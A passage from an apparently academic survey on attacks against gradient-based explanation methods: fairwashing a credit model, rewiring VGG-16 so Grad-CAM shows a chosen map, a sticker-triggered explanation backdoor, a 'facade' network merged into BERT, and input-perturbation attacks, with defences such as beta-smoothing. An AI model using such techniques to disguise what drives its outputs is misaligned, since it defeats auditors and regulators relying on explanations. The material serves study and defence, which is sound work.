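A map can satisfy this bound without looking like the target. Suppose the target is 0.5 on a tenth of the pixels and 0 everywhere else, like a thin drawing on an empty background. A blank map differs from it by an MSE of only 0.025, which is within the bound. The theorem shows that the attacker controls most directions, but experiments are needed to show whether a viewer would recognise the drawing.

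The ±0.5 limit must also hold in the coordinates fitted to the surface, which a limit on pixel values does not ensure. Suppose every image in a dataset is one uniform shade of grey, so that $d = 1$. The model's gradient is 0.5 at every pixel, and the attacker wants −0.5 at every pixel. Any model with the same outputs must respond the same way when all pixels brighten together, so its 784 gradient values must still add up to 392, while the target's add up to −392. The MSE cannot fall below 1, even though $d/D$ is 1/784, so the attacker cannot use a target that contradicts how the model's output changes across real data.

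Most pictures an attacker would want are not like this. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that a random direction has only about $\sqrt{d/D}$ of its length along the surface. For $d = 30$ and $D = 784$, that is about a fifth of the length, or 4% of the squared length. A drawing unrelated to the data should behave similarly.

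A stronger assumption is that the data lie exactly on the surface. If noise spreads them through even a thin layer around it, two models that agree everywhere in the layer must also have the same gradient there. To change the gradient, the attacker must then accept outputs that are only approximately equal. A steep slope changes the outputs more as the layer gets thicker, as with the mistakes in the tax figures. It is plausible that data lie exactly on a surface when one column is computed from another, but for photographs this is an idealisation.

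The proof covers the gradient, gradient times input and LRP with the ε-rule. Gradient times input always assigns zero importance to a pixel with value zero, so the attacker must either choose a target explanation that does the same or shift the data first. For LRP, the proof relies on the method's equivalence to gradient times input in ReLU networks. This leaves a gap, because the theorem only provides a smooth function, and LRP needs a network with layers.

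The proof does not cover IG for general networks. Most of the line from the baseline to the input usually lies off the surface, where the theorem does not determine the new model's values or gradients. IG's completeness property also constrains the sum of the values in its map.

The theorem also does not provide a method for an attacker to find the weights of such a network. For images, Anders and colleagues approximate the manipulated model by fine-tuning an existing one.

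### Models that agree on every possible input

The manifold theorem needs inputs that never occur. Two other constructions need no such gap, although each preserves something weaker than the scores.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use the fact that the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same function $q(x)$ to every score therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

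$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + q(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + q(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $q$, which the attacker chooses freely. Suppose the score for "dog" is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the score for "cat" is $x_1$. Adding $-2x_1 + 5x_2$ to both changes the map for "dog" from (2, 1) to (0, 6) but leaves the model's probabilities the same, so no test of those probabilities can detect the change.

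This attack depends on the convention of explaining a single pre-softmax score, which has no fixed meaning without the scores of the other classes. The gradient of the "dog" score minus the "cat" score is (1, 1) before and after the attack, and the gradients of the probabilities are also unchanged. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) criticises Grad-CAM-style methods for relying on a single class score.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, preserve only the predicted label. They start with any binary classifier and any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. Where the classifier predicts the positive class, they add a constant to the function to make it positive, and where it predicts the negative class, they subtract a constant to make it negative. The sign of the result gives the same label as the original classifier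 on every input. Adding or subtracting a constant does not change a gradient, so the new model has the unrelated function's gradients except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary. Its confidence may be much higher or lower than the original classifier's.

Black and colleagues studied why networks trained on the same task from different random starting points give different explanations, even without an attacker. On a German credit-risk dataset, models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

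### Rewiring a network against Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, not at the pixels. Viering and colleagues attack it by giving VGG-16 an extra feature map with very large values and a very large gradient, so the map dominates Grad-CAM's weighted sum. They then cancel the map's effect on the network's scores.

These requirements are compatible because the attacker can make sure that the map never changes. A large gradient means only that the scores would change sharply if the map did.

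The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters. In the first technique, Viering and colleagues add another with weights of zero and a bias of 100, so its feature map is 100 everywhere for any image. Pooling shrinks the map to 7 by 7 cells, and each cell feeds into every neuron of the next layer with a weight of 100. This adds 100 × 100 × 49 = 490,000 to each neuron's sum. They subtract the same number from each neuron's bias, much as Kindermans and colleagues used biases to cancel their shift. The scores stay the same, but the Grad-CAM map becomes a flat rectangle.

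The second technique replaces the constant with a picture of a smiley face, which the altered network adds to the extra map. The picture is the same for every input, so a bias can again cancel its effect.

A user who looks at several explanations will notice that they are all identical. In the third technique, a small network with random weights therefore produces the extra map from the image, so that each image gets a different, meaningless explanation. A fixed bias cannot cancel a map that varies. Viering and colleagues instead disconnect the map from the ordinary layers and add a function of it directly to every class score:

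$$G = 0.01 \times \mathrm{frac}\big(10{,}000 \times \text{sum of the map's values}\big)$$

Here frac keeps only the part of a number after the decimal point. $G$ is a sawtooth that climbs with a slope of 100, drops back to zero when it reaches 0.01, and repeats. It never changes a score by more than 0.01, but the attacker can make its slope as large as they like. Because every class receives the same $G$, the probabilities do not change, for the reason Srinivas and Fleuret give.

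Viering and colleagues tested the networks on the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of 50,000 labelled photographs. They scaled each heatmap so that its largest value was 1 and measured its distance to the target as the sum of the absolute differences between them.

| Network | Accuracy | Change in the scores | Distance to the target map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.592% | – | – |
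| Technique 1: flat map | 71.594% | 0.01713 | 0.00513 |
| Technique 2: smiley | 71.594% | 0.00454 | 0.01079 |
| Technique 3: varies with the image | 71.592% | 0.00000 | 0.05932 |

The accuracies differ by one photograph. In exact arithmetic the first two techniques would not change the scores, and Viering and colleagues attribute the small changes to rounding errors. Rounding probably also explains the zero for the third technique. The numbers inside frac are so large that a computer has no digits left for the part after the decimal point, so $G$ would always be computed as zero, while the software still calculates a slope of 100.

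They also built a triggered version, whose explanations are normal unless the image contains a certain sticker, in which case they highlight the sticker. It is as accurate as the original network on ordinary photographs and on photographs with stickers, where the accuracy of both networks drops to 69.048%. An auditor who does not know about the sticker could check thousands of heatmaps without finding anything wrong.

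Viering and colleagues acknowledge that someone who looks at the architecture or the code of any of the four networks can see the additions. They expect that an attacker could avoid this by repurposing some of the many redundant weights in large networks.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, came close to this with language models. They trained a small "facade" network that rates all answers as about equally likely but has a very large gradient on an irrelevant word, such as the first in the sentence. They then merged it with BERT, a widely used language model, by placing the two sets of weights side by side in each layer. The merged model has the same shape as the standard larger version of BERT and runs on that version's code. On a sentiment task, 99% of its predictions were identical to the original's. Measured by gradient, the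 first word was the most important in 8.3% of sentences before the merger and 99.5% after.

These maps use the gradient of the training loss, which Wang and colleagues calculate after the softmax. Explaining probabilities instead of scores would therefore not have prevented the attack. IG was much harder to fool. It ranked the first word highest in 2.2% of sentences before the attack and 2.8% after. That rose to 47.8% when Wang and colleagues also retrained the original model to have small gradients.

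### Are these gradients false?

One could object that none of this fools the explanation method, because if the attacker builds a model with a steep slope and the method shows a steep slope, the explanation is accurate.

This defence fails for the first two Grad-CAM techniques. The original and the rewired network give the same scores for every image, including images that would never occur in practice. The steep slope is with respect to an internal map that no input can change. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a requirement called implementation invariance, which says that two networks that produce the same output for every input should have the same explanation. The ordinary gradient at the pixels meets this requirement, but Grad-CAM does not, because it depends on how the network arranges its internal calculations. Viering and colleagues still consider Grad-CAM useful for normally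 trained networks, but point out that nobody knows exactly which assumptions it needs, so ordinary training might violate them by accident.

With the third technique, the slope is mathematically real but holds only over a tiny distance. The score can never move by more than 0.01, even where a slope of 100 suggests that a small step will change it a great deal.

The credit example is harder to judge because the two models really are different, and the gradient correctly describes the difference. If the government raised the tax rate from 40% to 45%, a man with an income of 0.5 would pay 0.225 in tax, and the manipulated model would give him 0.9 + 200.05 − 225, or about −24. The bank would reject almost everyone, while the original model's outputs would stay the same because it ignores taxes. A regulator who worries about reliability should want to know about the weights that cause this, and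 the gradient explanation shows them.

Ordinary training produces such slopes too. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks with one hidden layer, whose training data lie on a flat surface through the origin. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, and such a combination never points away from the surface. The part of the weights that does point away therefore keeps the random values it had before training. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the off-surface part of the gradient has a length of at least

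$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{2D}}$$

where $k/m$ is the share of hidden neurons that are active and $\ell$ is the number of dimensions outside the surface. If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are outside, this is about 0.35. Under further conditions, they also prove that a small step off the surface is enough to change the predicted class. The gradient is warning of a real weakness in that case, even though no honest input would trigger it.

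But a rejected applicant wants to know what decided her case, and she would infer from the map that it was income and taxes. Doubling her income from 0.5 to 1 would also double her tax, and her score would rise only from −0.85 to −0.80. The slopes of 400.1 and −1000 describe the effect of changing one figure while the other stays fixed, which she could not do without misreporting her income or tax.

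Bordt and colleagues side with the applicant, holding that an attribution with no meaningful relationship to the data is not an explanation, even if the highlighted features matter a lot to the model. To measure this relationship, they generated digit images from a known 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels. In a normally trained network, 0.31 of the gradient's length lay along the surface, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. Squared lengths add, so about 90% of the gradient's squared length was off the surface, even with no attacker. The share of length along the surface rose to 0.68 after adversarial training, which also trains the network on deliberately disturbed images.

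Bordt and colleagues also showed people the two parts of such maps and asked which looked more structured. In 600 comparisons, participants chose the on-surface part 580 times and never chose the off-surface part. This supports the view that the off-surface part means little to a human reader. However, Bordt and colleagues note that a random direction along the surface also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the model. They conclude that a map must relate to both the model and the data. High accuracy does not guarantee that a map relates to the data. They prove that a classifier can make no errors and still have gradients that point straight off the surface for almost half of the inputs.

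*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) shows that the two sides of the dispute are closely connected. When a little random noise is added to an input, some share of the change in the output comes from the noise that points off the surface. As the noise approaches zero, this share approaches the off-surface share of the squared gradient. A model whose maps consist mostly of off-surface directions therefore reacts mostly to unrealistic changes. In the credit example, the share is about 0.2% for the original model and more than 99.9999% for the manipulated one. Requiring the model to tolerate small errors in its inputs would rule out the bank's largest multipliers.

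The paper also explains why the off-surface part of the gradient has no correct value to check against. The best possible classifier gives each class its true probability for a given input, but inputs off the surface never occur, so those probabilities are undefined there.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose as a formal principle that judgements of an explanation should not depend on the model's off-surface behaviour. Their test, AXE, uses only real data. It tries to predict the model's decision for each person from its decisions for people with similar values of the features that the explanation ranks highest. For the bank, gender alone would predict every decision, whereas income and taxes would do about as well as a coin toss, so AXE would reject the fairwashed map. Rawal and colleagues report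 that AXE detected fairwashing in every case in their own experiments, which used tabular data, not images.

Some researchers defend explanations that use impossible inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging the effect of adding each one in every possible order. One version varies features independently and so creates combinations that never occur. The other respects the correlations in the data but can give importance to a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. With simulated drug responses, the version that respects correlations found more of the genes responsible. With real loan data, they replaced each applicant's most important features with average values, and the predicted risk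 of default fell much more when those features were chosen using the version that ignores correlations.

However, the loan experiment lets applicants change one feature while everything correlated with it stays fixed, which the woman with the tax return cannot do. For a linear model, the Shapley values that ignore correlations are each weight multiplied by the feature's difference from its average, so the bank's trick works on them without modification. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) warn in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that such values can hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes.

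The gradient in the credit example therefore correctly describes the model's robustness but misleads an auditor who is checking for discrimination. That auditor has to restrict the explanation to realistic changes, as Anders and colleagues do when they remove the off-surface part of the map. This requires knowing the surface. In the bank's case, a tax rule that anyone can look up defines it. For photographs, the auditor needs a second model to estimate it, and Sarpong and Commey point out that someone must then verify that model too.

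## Optimisation experiments on the input: small changes to an image

An attacker needs control over the system to shift an encoding or rebuild a network. An outsider may only be able to alter one image before the network receives it, but a change too small to see can still change which pixels the explanation map marks as important.

The function max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger of two numbers, shows how a small change to the input can alter the gradient without changing the output. At (1.00, 0.99) the function equals 1.00 and its gradient is (1, 0), because only the first feature affects the result. At (0.99, 1.00) it still equals 1.00, but its gradient is (0, 1). Each feature has changed by only 0.01, yet all of the importance has moved from the first to the second.

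This function is a small ReLU network, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Larger ReLU networks also consist of linear pieces that meet at kinks. As Sarpong and Commey put it, the prediction is piecewise linear but the gradient is piecewise constant, so moving the input across a kink barely changes the score while the gradient jumps. The attacker has to find nearby kinks where the map changes in the way the attacker wants.

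Gradient times input and IG with baseline (0, 0) flip in the same way, IG because the whole line from the baseline to the input stays on one side of the kink. With baseline (0, 0.5), nearly all of the line lies on the other side, and the IG map changes only from (0.02, 0.48) to (0, 0.50). Whether averaging along a line keeps the map stable therefore depends on where the line runs.

### Moving the importance to other pixels

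Ghorbani and colleagues published the first attack of this kind. They take the absolute values of a map, rescale them to add up to 1, and then search for an altered image whose map differs as much as possible from the original. They measure the difference $D$ in one of three ways:

$$D_{\text{top-}k} = -\sum_{i \in B} h_i(x), \qquad D_{\text{centre}} = \lVert C(x) - C(x_0) \rVert, \qquad D_{\text{region}} = \sum_{i \in A} h_i(x)$$

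The top-k attack lowers the importance of $B$, the k pixels that mattered most in the original image $x_0$. The centre-of-mass attack moves $C$, the average pixel position weighted by importance, as far as possible. The region-targeted attack concentrates importance in an area $A$ that the attacker chooses.

The search is the same for all three. At each step, the attacker calculates how $D$ depends on each pixel and moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases $D$:

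$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D\big)$$

Because the attacker uses only the sign, a pixel with a tiny effect moves as far as one with a large effect, and thousands of weak effects add up. If a pixel moves more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the attacker moves it back to that limit. The attacker ignores the prediction during these steps. At the end, the attacker compares the images from all the steps and keeps the one with the largest $D$ that still has the original predicted class.

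Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$ on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They explained the predictions of SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, with the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT. For comparison, they added random noise that moved each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8$, about 3% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 255, this noise alone pushed more than 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels out of the top 1,000 for all three methods.

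That figure overstates how much the maps changed. The top 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of an image of the usual size, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of them. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. If a thin bright edge moves sideways by one pixel, the overlap can fall to zero without a viewer noticing. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Rethinking Robustness* that top-k overlap and rank correlation can penalise a map unfairly.

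The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks had similar effects, lowering both the overlap and the rank correlation much more than noise did. However, the centre-of-mass attack changed how the maps looked the most. Of the measures, the distance the centre moved agreed best with Ghorbani and colleagues' own impression of how different two maps looked. The network's confidence did not change significantly. IG was the hardest method to attack on every measure.

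There is less evidence for the region-targeted attack. In the main example, the network correctly recognises a trailer truck, and after the attack the maps of all three methods highlight a cloud above it. Ghorbani and colleagues give no average for this attack because someone has to choose a region for each image.

They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. On 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the original five most influential training images remained in the top five after a single step of size 8.

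### Why a small change is enough

Ghorbani and colleagues explain these results with the Hessian $H$, the table of the score's second derivatives. If the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the input, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so nobody can change its gradient by changing the input. The simplest vulnerable model is a single neuron, $f(x) = g(w^T x)$, where $g$ is a curved function. The relative change in each feature's gradient is then

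$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i} = w^T\delta \; \frac{g''(w^T x)}{g'(w^T x)}$$

The attacker can set $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which makes $w^T\delta$ equal to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and all its entries have the same size, this sum is $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. That is about 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and about 388 for one of 224 by 224. The same limit per pixel, $\epsilon$, therefore has seven times the effect on the larger image.

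This fits the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of such small colour photographs, where the maps were harder to change than on ImageNet. The support is loose because the two datasets also had different networks.

The single neuron is a flawed illustration because its gradient changes by the same proportion for every feature, so the map stays the same once it has been rescaled to add up to 1. For the rescaled map to change, the network must have at least two neurons with different weights, as max(x₁, x₂) does. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer whose neurons have perpendicular weight vectors. The network's gradient is a mixture of those vectors. The most effective way to change the map is to step along one of them, which changes that neuron's share of the mixture. The score rises fastest along the gradient itself, which generally points in a different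 direction.

An attacker wants to change the explanation map without changing the prediction, but in a single neuron the same step changes both. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most affects the prediction and the direction that most affects the map, and found them close to perpendicular. But two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The test therefore shows that the two kinds of attack are different, but it doesn't show that the network has a special structure that separates them.

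### Fragile explanations and broken methods

The gradient is meant to measure how the score responds to tiny changes at one input, and it does this correctly both before and after the attack. The two maps differ because the network responds differently at the two inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken.

The toy case supports this. At (1.00, 0.99), the map (1, 0) is right about changes smaller than 0.01. For example, raising the second feature by 0.005 does nothing. But hardly any user is asking about changes that small. A user who sees the map will probably conclude that the second feature is irrelevant, even though raising it by 0.02 would change the result.

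Kiourti and colleagues argue that most tests of explanation methods measure the network's weaknesses rather than the explanation method's, because the network may process two images differently even when they look alike to a person. In one example, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies of an image. They propose comparing two explanation maps only if the images are close and the network gives the predicted class nearly the same score for both. To find such images, they train a generator, a second network that produces variations on the original. They then average the difference between the maps.

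This is a reasonable complaint about a test that checks only the predicted class, but it does not remove the problem, since max(x₁, x₂) has exactly the same value at both points and its gradient still flips. An average over generated images can also miss the rare image an attacker would look for.

### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues put a much tighter limit on the outputs and also asked for more from the map, which had to match a complete target picture. Their attack minimises

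$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma \, \lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered image, $h^t$ is the target map, and $g$ gives the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second holds the outputs in place, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The attacker starts from the original image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce the total, keeping every pixel within the valid range.

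This search cannot start with a ReLU network. To adjust the pixels, the attacker needs to know how the map responds to them. For the gradient explanation, this means taking a second derivative, and the second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink. At (1.00, 0.99) in the toy case, a step of 0.001 in any direction leaves the map at exactly (1, 0), so the attacker cannot tell that the map would flip a little further on.

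Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU during the search with softplus, a curved function that resembles it:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A larger β gives softplus a sharper bend and keeps the substitute network closer to the real ReLU network, but a smaller β makes distant kinks noticeable. With β = 10, raising x₂ by 0.001 lowers the first feature's importance by 0.0025, so the attacker can work out which way to change the input. In most runs, Dombrowski and colleagues raised β gradually from 10 to 100, although this helped only slightly. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues had already used softplus in place of ReLU.

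For each run, Dombrowski and colleagues picked two random ImageNet photographs and altered one, using the other's explanation map as the target. They did this on VGG-16 for 100 images with each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, IG, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. In their main illustration, a photograph of a dog gets the explanation map of a cat. In another, the map contains the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

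The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in class probabilities was around 0.001, so a system that monitors only the outputs would have almost nothing to detect.

Unlike the earlier attack, this one has no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, and its formula does not penalise large changes to the image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead checked afterwards, with similarity measures and by eye, that the altered images looked like the originals, and uploaded the results of all runs for readers to judge. They got similar results for the gradient on three other networks, and showed two examples for LRP on CIFAR-10.

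Some later summaries claim more than these experiments showed. Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM among the methods that the two papers attacked, but neither paper tested it. They also write that the change in the map can be arbitrarily large, which is impossible for maps whose values always add up to 1.

### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a limit on how far an attacker can change the gradient map. All inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. If an attacker keeps the score fixed by moving along this surface, the gradient turns only as fast as the surface bends.

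For a softplus network, with $h$ as the gradient rescaled to length 1, the theorem is

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}| \, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta \, C \, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs with the same score, and $|\lambda_{\max}|$ is the surface's largest curvature in the neighbourhood, or how sharply it bends at its sharpest point. The geodesic distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest route between the inputs along the surface. This route can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look identical can still have very different maps.

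The second inequality bounds the curvature by the product of β, which sets how sharp each bend is, and a constant $C$, which depends on the network's weights. The proof bounds the Hessian by β times a sum of products of the layers' weight sizes, then divides by the length of the gradient to bound the curvature. $C$ is therefore large if the weights are large or if the gradient is very short somewhere nearby.

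In the toy case, replacing the ReLU with softplus makes the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) exactly (s, 1 − s), where $s = 1/(1 + e^{-0.01\beta})$.

| β | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in direction | Curvature × distance | Map at (1.00, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | no limit | (1, 0) |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | 13 | (1.00, 0.00) |
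| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | 1.04 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.99, 0.01) |
| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.01 | 0.01 | (0.62, 0.38) |

At β = 1, the gradient barely changes and the bound is almost exact. At β = 1,000, the bound is useless because two unit vectors cannot differ by more than 2 anyway. The path along the surface is also longer at this β, 0.019 instead of 0.014, because it goes around a sharp corner.

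For real networks, the bound with $C$ is far too loose to certify anything. If each of the 16 layers of a network like VGG-16 had weights of size 10, the sum in $C$ would exceed $10^{32}$. The bound is still useful because it is proportional to β, which the user can choose. The theorem covers only the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar to hold for methods like LRP, because their experiments gave similar results, but they leave the proof to future work.

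### Smoothing the explanation

The bound suggests an easy defence, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. The user keeps the original network for predictions but replaces its ReLUs with softplus, with β around 1, when calculating the map. On images manipulated by an attacker who had not anticipated this defence, lowering β made the target explanation fade and the original one return for all six methods.

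SmoothGrad has a similar effect. In the toy case, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature gives an average map of about (0.53, 0.47) before the attack and (0.47, 0.53) after it. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single neuron, softplus gives exactly the map SmoothGrad would give with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and a particular noise distribution. For deeper networks, they only observe that the maps look alike. β-smoothing takes less computation than SmoothGrad because it needs only one forward and backward pass.

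An attacker who knows about the smoothing can include it in the search. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with β = 0.8. The manipulated maps resembled their targets less than without smoothing, for all six methods and on all three similarity measures, and the changes to the images were as visible or slightly more visible. SmoothGrad did about as well as β-smoothing in their comparison, and both defences made attacks harder but did not rule them out.

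However, most of the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, whereas most of those on unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500. The attacks on smoothed maps also generally used smaller step sizes. Smooth functions may need fewer steps, but a determined attacker would keep going, so the experiment probably overstates the protection somewhat.

Smoothing also changes the function that the map explains. With β = 1, the toy function returns 1.69 instead of 1.00 at both points. Near the tie, (0.5, 0.5) is arguably a better explanation than (1, 0), because either feature could easily have been the larger one. At (1.00, 0.50), where the first feature clearly decides the result, β = 1 gives (0.62, 0.38), which makes the second feature look far more important than it is. Here β = 10 works well in both cases, but the right value depends on the scale of the features and weights.

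Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that gradient maps with a small β start to look like those of LRP, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution. The last two are among the methods whose maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomised. If smoothed gradients share this property, they are more stable partly because they depend less on what the network has learned.

### Attacks with less access, and on newer networks

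Both of the original attacks need the network's weights. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a single-step attack that needs only the network's predictions and explanation maps. The attacker looks up the network's second most likely class for an image, say "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and finds the image that the network labels as a cat with the highest confidence. The attacker then takes the pixel values with the highest positive importance from the cat image and blends them into the photograph of the dog, so that a small fraction $\alpha$ of each blended value comes from the cat image.

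Pesce and colleagues tested this against Gaussian noise on ImageNet, using ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them with the same kind of architecture as language models. The results below use $\alpha = 0.06$ and the top 10% of values. The change in the map is the sum of absolute differences as a percentage of the original map's total, and can exceed 100%.

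| Network and method | Change in map: attack | Change in map: noise | Change in confidence: attack | Change in confidence: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.50 points | 0.93 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33 points | 0.93 points |
| ViT-B16, gradient | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.76 points | 0.46 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41 points | 0.46 points |

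On ResNet-18, the attack has little more effect than noise. With the faintest blend and the top 1% of values, noise even changed the maps from DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines, by 15.1%, against 11.5% for the attack. On the transformer, the attack is clearly stronger than noise at the same setting. But noise with $\alpha = 0.15$ on 20% of the values changed the transformer's gradient maps by 75.0% and its confidence by 1.72 points, almost the same as the attack. Compared with noise, the attack lets the attacker alter the image more faintly, but it gives no control over where the importance goes.

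*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) presents X-Shift, an attack that aims to control which part of an image the explanation highlights. It targets CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP represents each patch of the image and each piece of text as a list of numbers, and the main explanation is a heatmap of how similar each patch is to the text. This heatmap is not a gradient, but the attacker uses gradients to alter a limited number of pixels so that chosen patches resemble a different text. In one example, CLIP still recognises a bench, but the heatmap now highlights the background.

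The average effect is smaller than the effect in the pictures. Babadi and Karimipour divide the number of top patches in both maps by the number in either. On ImageNet, this ratio was between 0.45 and 0.55 for three versions of CLIP, so roughly 62 to 71% of the most important patches stayed among the most important after the attack. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, 84 to 93% did. No class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average.

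There is also some doubt about what moves the heatmap. The overlap score was 0.79 for the full attack and 0.72 when Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of the formula meant to shift the explanation. A lower score means a larger shift, so the version designed only to preserve the prediction changed the heatmap more, although they describe the full attack as causing the larger shift. The experiment shows that CLIP's heatmaps can change while its predictions hold, but gives little reason to believe that an attacker can reliably steer the heatmaps.

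### Training networks to have steadier maps

Users who can retrain the network have other options. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested limiting the size of each layer's weights, which limits how fast the gradient can change, but they did not test the idea. Later researchers have mostly penalised curvature during training or used adversarial training.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared normal and adversarial training on three image datasets. They added Gaussian noise to 1,000 test images, kept the noisy copies whose predictions had not changed, and compared the saliency maps. Adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets and concentrated the importance on fewer pixels.

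A different measure, relative output stability, became worse. It compares the change in the map with the change in the network's scores, and lower values are better. Bhusal and colleagues partly reversed this decline by adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training.

| Dataset | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: adversarial | Output stability of the gradient: normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
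|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | 89.9% | 79.9% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (10 ImageNet classes) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The two results are compatible. Adversarial training makes the network's scores change less when the image changes a little, so the map can look unstable relative to the scores even though it has itself become steadier. The first result matters more for someone worried about small changes to an image. Neither result measures resistance to an attack, because random noise is much weaker than a search for the worst possible change. Adversarial training also severely reduces accuracy, by 10 to 26 percentage points. It does not stop the model's owner from manipulating the explanations either, as Heo and colleagues still did so by fine-tuning an adversarially trained network.

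In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) explain why the importance becomes more concentrated. They prove that training a network with one hidden layer on an objective closely related to adversarial training favours accurate classifiers whose gradients have a small sum of absolute values. Penalising this sum tends to push many of the values to zero. They found the same pattern in larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

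This result concerns the size of the gradient, whereas the curvature bound depends on how fast the gradient changes direction. Because the bound divides the Hessian by the gradient's length, a network with shorter gradients could have a less stable map unless its Hessian shrinks at least as much. Sparse maps are easier to read, but sparsity is not evidence that they are hard to manipulate.

Another obstacle is that penalising curvature directly makes training about four times slower, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They propose instead raising the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Large steps tend to move the weights out of sharply curved regions of the training loss and into flatter ones. Under several simplifying assumptions, they prove that this also reduces the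 network's curvature with respect to its input. Their experiments with a convolutional network and a vision transformer support this, and the method adds almost no computation.

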